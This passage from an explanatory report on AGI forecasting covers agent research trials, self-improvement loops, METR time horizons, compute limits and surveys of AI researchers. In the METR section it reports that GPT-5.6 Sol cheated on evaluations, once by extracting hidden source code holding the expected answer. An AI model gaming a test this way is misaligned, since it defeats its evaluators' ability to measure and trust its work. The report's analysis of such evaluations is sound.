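Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that no model could have read the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, and six days. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

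They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done all the engineering, including searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents mostly failed at judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers read their drafts, and the one set up to judge the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats, although they needed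 a new approach. Viet Nguyen, one of the human graders, said it was "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to a general negative conclusion.

This result supports the earlier worry about training models on tasks without checkable answers. Agents have already beaten human experts at research with a definite score, such as making a small language model train faster. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could score open-ended work, since the reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders. But these reviewers saw only two bad papers, and they might reject good ones just as readily.

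Two projects are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them. Conference standards are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. However, the scores were so low that these limitations are unlikely to reverse the verdict. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced much the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the finding describes mid-2026. It also does not show how much of a leading company's progress depends on this kind of research and how much comes from patiently improving a known score.

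### How AI could speed up its own development

Some people expect AGI soon largely because they expect AI to take over AI research. Meta's chief AI officer said that forthcoming models could automate it and improve themselves beyond human ability, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In November 2026, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, and mentioned a possible runaway loop in research. The loop works like this:

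1. Researchers, with help from AI systems, find better methods of training models.
2. With those methods, the same chips produce a more capable model.
3. The new model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. The next improvement in methods comes sooner than it would have without that help.

Nearly every technology has had some loop of this kind. For example, engineers use computers to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues define a much stronger condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no more people or chips. Even a strong loop may not meet this condition, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

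Suppose, for example, that a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its training method from 1 to 2, so that it can produce an equally capable model with half the computation. The next doubling, from 2 to 4, is twice as large a step, so the company must work twice as fast to finish it in another 12 months. The table shows how long each doubling takes, depending on how much the previous one raised the company's pace.

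| Doubling | Pace rises 1.4 times | Pace rises 2 times | Pace rises 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |

If the pace rises 1.4 times with each doubling, progress slows down even though better methods speed up research at every stage. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Progress is steady if the pace doubles, and each improvement brings the next one sooner only if the pace more than doubles.

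Taken literally, a rise of 2.8 times would fit infinitely many doublings into about 41 months. No laboratory could do that, because it has to train, check and deploy each model before that model can help with the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity on a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that the time each loop takes matters a great deal. If each loop takes at least three months, a laboratory could complete at most four a year, even though the improvements might still get larger each time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates this delay from the strength of the loop and from the rising difficulty of further progress. It also allows for some of the gain to be lost, for example when a promising method fails in a full-sized model.

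### What chips and experiments limit

A company can make as many copies as it likes of an AI that does research, but each copy needs chips to run on, and testing its ideas also takes chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other work that never reached a product. Suppose a company has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and AI raises the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000. The company can still test only 100, so it gains only if the AI can tell which 100 are worth testing. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this kind of judgement.

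Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues mention one inconclusive attempt to measure this from changes in prices. They also cite evidence that many improvements in method have helped large models more than small ones. If so, a company that found better methods but stopped adding chips would eventually stop benefiting from them. Some improvements can also bring only small gains. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no AI can more than double its speed by rewriting it.

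Money eases some of these limits. A more capable model brings in more income, which the company can spend on chips and data to develop better models. This feedback loop adds to the one in research, but it is slower because data centres take time to build. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

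Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three numbers. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from a better model) × (gain in ability from better methods) > 1

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the effort going into research had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the gain in ability from better methods at about 6.5, based on how the index rises with computing power. The remaining number, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. If a point increases research effort by less than about 15 per cent, the next point will take longer than the last.

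Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as fast, each point multiplies their speed by the sixteenth root of 4, a gain of about 9 per cent. That falls short of 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points could also hide a much larger gain from the latest models.

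The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that methods across all stages of training improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, so a fourfold speed-up would be enough. But a twofold speed-up, the top of the range in METR's survey, comes to only about 4 per cent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, given how much more computing OpenAI now devotes to internal coding, which would raise the threshold again. The companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own models.

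Even a loop that sustained itself might not lead straight to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is more likely, at first, in work with checkable answers. Progress there could speed up AI research without making a model better at hiring people or settling a legal dispute. But such a system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its training ends. Critics of the present method say it lacks both abilities, and a model that had them could spread quickly to other kinds of work.

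## Forecasting by extending trends

Many forecasts that put AGI within a few years are made by extending a trend. The forecaster measures successive AI systems, finds that the results have grown steadily, and calculates when they will reach a chosen level if the growth continues. This doesn't require a theory of intelligence or a judgment about whether the present method lacks something important. The most influential chart of such a trend is METR's, which plots models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

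### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Since January 2026 it has used 228 of them, and they take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
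2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable time, experts estimate one.
3. Each model attempts every task several times, working through a harness.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length of task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

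The curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and the 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β roughly 0.6. The formula then gives the model a 70 per cent chance on a three-hour task and a 17 per cent chance on one that takes a working month. But no task in the collection takes longer than 30 hours, so nobody has checked the 17 per cent figure.

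A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an employee who knew the code would often need less time.

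### The series from GPT-4 onwards

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
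| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction but the figure for Opus 4.5 does not, so the real jump between them was probably a little larger than the table shows.

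In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection has too few long tasks. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February, a METR (2026) progress report had already described the whole collection as nearly saturated.

Near that limit, the result depends heavily on how the analyst handles the data. In March METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways:

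| Method | 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks and correcting for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

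In the second row, better results on short tasks reduce the 50 per cent horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When a strong model fails a few easy tasks, the fitted curve has to be shallower, so it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50 per cent horizon but nearly doubles the 80 per cent horizon. The correction for human times is very uncertain, since METR can't know the true values. The private-task figure is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

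A single scoring decision can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

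Outside critics have made related complaints. *How to game the METR plot* says that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the second model was obviously better. The intervals mostly reflect which tasks METR happened to choose, and all the models face much the same tasks, so the overlap is a less serious problem than it sounds.

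The critics are right about short periods, but the growth over several years is beyond reasonable doubt. The horizon rose about 46-fold in three years, even when measured from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.6's.

### Working the extrapolation

In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days based on a line fitted to all models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. METR originally rounded the long-run figure to seven months, or 213 days, and 207 days is a reasonable value between that and 196.

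Suppose a forecaster decides that the important milestone is a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the trend would reach the milestone in January 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, but not until about April 2028 if each took 207 days.

Another forecaster might require 80 per cent success and a working year of 2,000 hours. The best 80 per cent horizon in May 2026 was about 3.1 hours, so that milestone is 9.3 doublings away. The table shows both calculations and the other two combinations. The faster pace in the 80 per cent rows is a doubling every four months, in line with recent estimates.

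| Starting point | Milestone | Doublings | Faster pace | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50 per cent, February 2026 | Working month | 3.8 | January 2027 | April 2028 |
| 12 hours at 50 per cent, February 2026 | Working year | 7.4 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80 per cent, May 2026 | Working month | 5.8 | April 2028 | August 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80 per cent, May 2026 | Working year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | August 2031 |

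All eight dates come from the same kind of measurement, yet they differ by up to four and a half years because forecasters can choose different milestones, success rates and years of data to fit. The starting value usually matters less. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours instead of 12, every date in the first two rows moves later by the time of one doubling, or three to seven months. The scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol matters more, because the two estimates of its horizon, 11.3 and 270 hours, are 4.6 doublings apart. That is over a year of progress at the faster pace and two and a half years at the slower one.

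None of these milestones is AGI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has pointed out that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. A month might be enough if large projects break down into month-long pieces, but even a year might be too short if the hard part of a job is what an employee learns over ten years of doing it. METR also counts a task as long only if its later steps depend on what happened earlier, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. It's unclear how many jobs contain year-long tasks of this kind.

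A different definition of the time horizon can even leave no date to forecast. People fail long tasks too, so the horizon could be defined as the task length at which a model becomes less likely to succeed than a person. If the two success curves fall at almost the same rate, they cross only at a very long task length or never. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model with people in this way to get the value in its title, about 845,000 years. Nobody should take that figure literally, but a comparison with people arguably fits most definitions of AGI better than a fixed 50 per cent success rate does.

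Two recent forecasts based on trends underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected the best 50 per cent horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 5 March that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours and that her forecast felt much too conservative. The other forecast was for the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its median projection was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the model did so well that its horizon was hard to measure precisely.

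### Whether the trend holds in real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program has to be able to score them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields, but the time horizons themselves differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Extending the software trend alone therefore can't predict when models will be able to do every job.

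Companies have begun to publish figures for actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 70 per cent success on three-hour tasks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents, presumably using stronger models, had a success rate of 46 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

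In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He is clearly right that the gap is large. Part of it may come from a difference in how task times were measured, if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, because METR timed newcomers.

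His claim about speed is less secure. He relies on the 80 per cent horizon over a short period, from June to October. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so this comparison is rough too.

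METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the software line to AGI is assuming that abilities like these will improve too, and nobody has a comparable trend line for them yet.

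### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor trend lines because models' scores go from near zero to near perfect within a year or two. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit the results. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, the method can compare A with C even though A and C took no test in common.

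GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order depends on the subject. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable scores 167.

Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI has found that progress sped up on three measures, but all three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

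The index is more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down than for predicting when AGI will arrive. A higher score means a better model, but the step from 150 to 160 may not add as much useful ability as the step from 160 to 170. No score marks AGI either, so a forecaster who extends the line has to choose a milestone, as with METR's chart.

### Cotra's biological anchors

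An older approach starts from what goes into an AI system, above all computing power. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind. She wanted to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs. Her central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
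2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine of similar ability.
3. Reduce that requirement year by year as training methods improve.
4. Project how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.
5. Find when the affordable amount overtakes the required one.

The anchors come in the second step. A person has lived about 10^9 seconds by age 32, so one lifetime of learning comes to about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 operations. Several other anchors lie in between, most of them based on how much training a brain-sized neural network might need. She weighted each anchor and combined them into a distribution with a median of about 2050.

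The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. If the computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, grew tenfold a year, it would reach the lowest anchor 17 years before the highest. The lowest anchor, a human lifetime's worth of computation, has already proved too low as it stands. DeepMind's Chinchilla used close to that much in 2022, about 6 × 10^23 operations, and was nowhere near transformative. Cotra had expected something like this and gave that anchor little weight.

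Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole comparison in 2021 because engineers may build a machine that uses computation quite differently from a brain. Nobody could have predicted when the first aeroplane would fly from how much energy a bird uses. Defenders can answer that the anchors at least give roughly the right range for the amount of computation needed, but that range is too wide to narrow the date much.

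In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI forward by ten years, to about 2040, partly because she had adopted a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has combined both approaches. The model it published at the end of 2025 starts from chips and researchers, converts them into METR's time horizons, and lets AI speed up its own development along the way. In outline, it repeats these steps through simulated time:

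1. Project how much computing power and how many researchers a leading company will have. Their growth slows in later years.
2. Combine programming work with computing power for experiments to find how many experiments the company can run. Adjust for "research taste", the skill of choosing good ones.
3. Turn that research into better training methods, and multiply by the size of training runs. The product is "effective compute", the computation that would have achieved the same result with older methods.
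4. Convert effective compute into a time horizon at 80 per cent success.
5. When the horizon reaches a chosen length, count programming at the company as fully automated. AI later takes over research taste too, and the faster research feeds back into the next round.

The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain numbers, which produces a spread of dates. One of the most important of these numbers is the horizon needed to automate programming. The group has to choose it by judgement, since no company has fully automated its programming.

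Forecasts also depend on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. It might be, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two might require several. But the forecast date is extremely sensitive to how much faster each doubling gets, which nobody can measure well. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 months, because 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. If each takes only 5 per cent less time, they fit into 80 months, which puts the end point more than three years later.

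The starting horizon also has no effect on the date in that calculation. A model that begins at one minute and a model that begins at ten hours would both reach an infinite horizon after 40 months, although the second starts out far more capable. The assumption could still be right, and the AI Futures model has other parts that can delay the result. But when a forecaster uses a strongly accelerating curve, the forecast depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape, which the data do little to test. METR found in 2025 that a plain exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, though a few years of data can't rule out a later change in the trend.

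Naam's criticism applies here too, because the model uses horizons from tidy tasks to estimate when AI can do a company's real programming. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential models like this one, as happens with climate models, and to compare the models' predictions with what happens. This model's assumptions are at least open to that kind of test.

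### How long the inputs can keep growing

Every method so far assumes something about computing power, whether or not it appears in the calculation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The cost of the largest training runs grew more slowly, about 2.4-fold a year, in part because chips improved. At that rate, the researchers expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

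Cost will limit this growth within about a decade. If the cost of a single training run grows 2.4 times a year from a billion dollars in 2027, it will reach a trillion dollars in about 2035 and exceed the output of the whole world economy a few years later. Spending could keep growing at this pace for some time yet if AI brings in enough revenue to pay for it.

Electricity and chips may become limits sooner. In a separate 2024 study, Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints. A run of that size would need several gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce, and developers might have to spread it over many sites. Specialised memory and the packaging that connects it to the processors would limit chip production more than the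 silicon itself, because factories for both take years to expand.

Ord expects growth in these inputs to slow. Part of the past growth in computing power came from companies spending more and from manufacturers switching existing capacity to AI chips, and neither can continue indefinitely. If AI's share of advanced chip production rises from 5 to 40 per cent, for example, the supply of AI chips grows eightfold without any new factories. Raising the share from 40 to 100 per cent multiplies the supply by only 2.5, and after that it can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. He expects growth in training text to slow too, because developers have already used much of what people have written and each year's new books and papers add little.

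Reinforcement learning may have supplied another one-off gain. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly increasing the computing power they devoted to it. A company can easily multiply a small part of its budget by ten, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The article therefore expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update doesn't show such a slowdown, but horizons this long are so hard to measure that a modest one wouldn't be obvious.

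If computing power grows more slowly, progress need not slow as much, because better methods can make up for some of the difference. In November 2026 METR assessed research at Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

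How much a slowdown delays the forecast date depends on when it begins. With a doubling time of four months, the trend reaches tasks that take a working year, at 80 per cent success, in mid-2029. If the doubling time rose to eight months at the start of 2029, most of the doublings would already have happened, and the date would slip only to late 2029. If it rose at the start of 2027, the date would slip to late 2031.

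## Forecasting by asking experts and forecasters

A forecaster who extends a trend must decide which milestone counts as AGI and how long the trend will last. Another approach is to ask many informed people for a date and let each weigh the evidence. Typical answers range from the early 2030s to the next century. Much of that range comes from how the organisers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

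### Four surveys of AI researchers

Polls of this kind go back at least to the early 1970s, when Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The polls stayed small for decades. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* lists one with 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI and another with 35 at a 2011 conference, where the median estimate for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Müller and Bostrom's own survey, in 2012 and 2013, drew 170 replies. Only 29 came from the 100 most cited researchers in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and the group most likely to reply was AGI specialists, who might be expected to predict early dates.

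AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run a much larger series of surveys. It contacts every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, and its questions have stayed almost unchanged since 2016. The table shows the years in which the combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
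| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The first row's date for full automation comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the fourth survey. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, 21 months after researchers answered it, so it can't reflect anything they learned from the models of 2025 and 2026.

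The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward 13 years in the next year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027, two years earlier than in 2022. But researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, in both years, and the expected date came forward by only one year on average. For 11 of the 32 tasks, it moved later.

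This could be reasonable. A researcher who saw one language model write essays, code and exam answers might conclude that a single method could eventually do everything, without expecting it to do any particular task much sooner. Or the answers to the general question may reflect the mood of the field, which had changed a lot that year. The survey can't separate these explanations, but answers to the more concrete questions hardly changed, which is a reason for caution about treating the 13-year shift as a measurement of technical progress.

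### Why the gap between tasks and occupations matters

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task, though the two dates should be nearly the same. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the researchers who answered each one.

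The questions differed in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. People asked about full automation had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. (The most common category for that job was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, which is surprising now that AI tools are most advanced in software.) 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Grace and colleagues had told them to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself, but respondents may have skimmed the instruction.

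Whatever the cause, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the forecast date for HLMI back by 69 years, while eight years of progress, including the whole rise of large language models, brought it forward by 19. If the two questions describe roughly the same event, at least one of the answers is wrong by decades, and nobody can tell which from the survey.

The gap also lets writers choose the answer they like. Adamczewski (2024) found in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that HLMI dates had received far more coverage than full-automation dates, though Grace and colleagues gave both equal prominence. A reader who has heard only that "AI researchers expect AGI by 2047" doesn't know about the later date. The gap has since narrowed to 56 years, which is still longer than the expected wait for HLMI.

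### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also divided respondents at random between two formats. Half of them named years for given probabilities, and the others gave probabilities for given numbers of years. Someone with a clear forecast in mind should describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski reports the median raw answers from 2023:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
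|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 10% | 5 | 40 |
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Years until the chance is 90% | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year typically put even odds of HLMI 20 years away. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30 per cent, and gave 50 per cent only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues turned the answers into curves, which put even odds 17 years away (about 2040) for the first format and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to get the published date of 2047.

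One plausible reason is that a person asked for the year when the chance reaches 90 per cent has to picture the event happening at some point. Respondents could write "never", but the format didn't encourage it, whereas a probability of zero is an ordinary answer in the other format. Whatever the reason, many respondents evidently had no forecast in mind until they were asked, and the question helped to shape the one they gave.

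Even the question format that produces later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined result of 2022, which was about 37 years away. So the framing effect makes the forecast date doubtful, but it doesn't explain the recent shift towards earlier dates.

### Turning many answers into one curve

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but not always through three. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave 90 per cent for 150 years ahead, where the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. He then tried more flexible curves, and the combined result hardly changed.

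How the analysts average the curves matters much more. Suppose three researchers give AGI chances of 0, 5 and 70 per cent by 2035. The mean is 25 per cent and the median is 5. Grace and colleagues use the mean. An enthusiastic minority raises it in the early years and a sceptical minority lowers it in the later ones, so their combined curve starts rising sooner and levels off later than the median curve. Both methods are defensible, and Adamczewski, who prefers the median, says he has very low confidence that it is better.

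Averaging the years does not give a useful forecast. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also merged the two questions about tasks and occupations, on the view that they describe nearly the same thing. The table compares his combined forecast with his reconstruction of the original ones. (His date for even odds of full automation differs slightly from the published 2116.)

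| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging makes sense if the gap comes only from how the questions were worded. But if respondents had two different events in mind, such as software that can do office work and robots that can do everything, then 2073 is not a forecast for either one. He is only moderately confident about merging them himself.

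His other recommendation, to show how far the respondents disagree, is harder to dispute. In his merged forecast, a quarter of them gave less than a 1 per cent chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60 per cent. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, many answers are near zero and many others near 100 per cent, so an average between them describes almost nobody's opinion. Researchers may not realise how divided they are. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44 per cent answered "Not much".

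### Who answers and who doesn't

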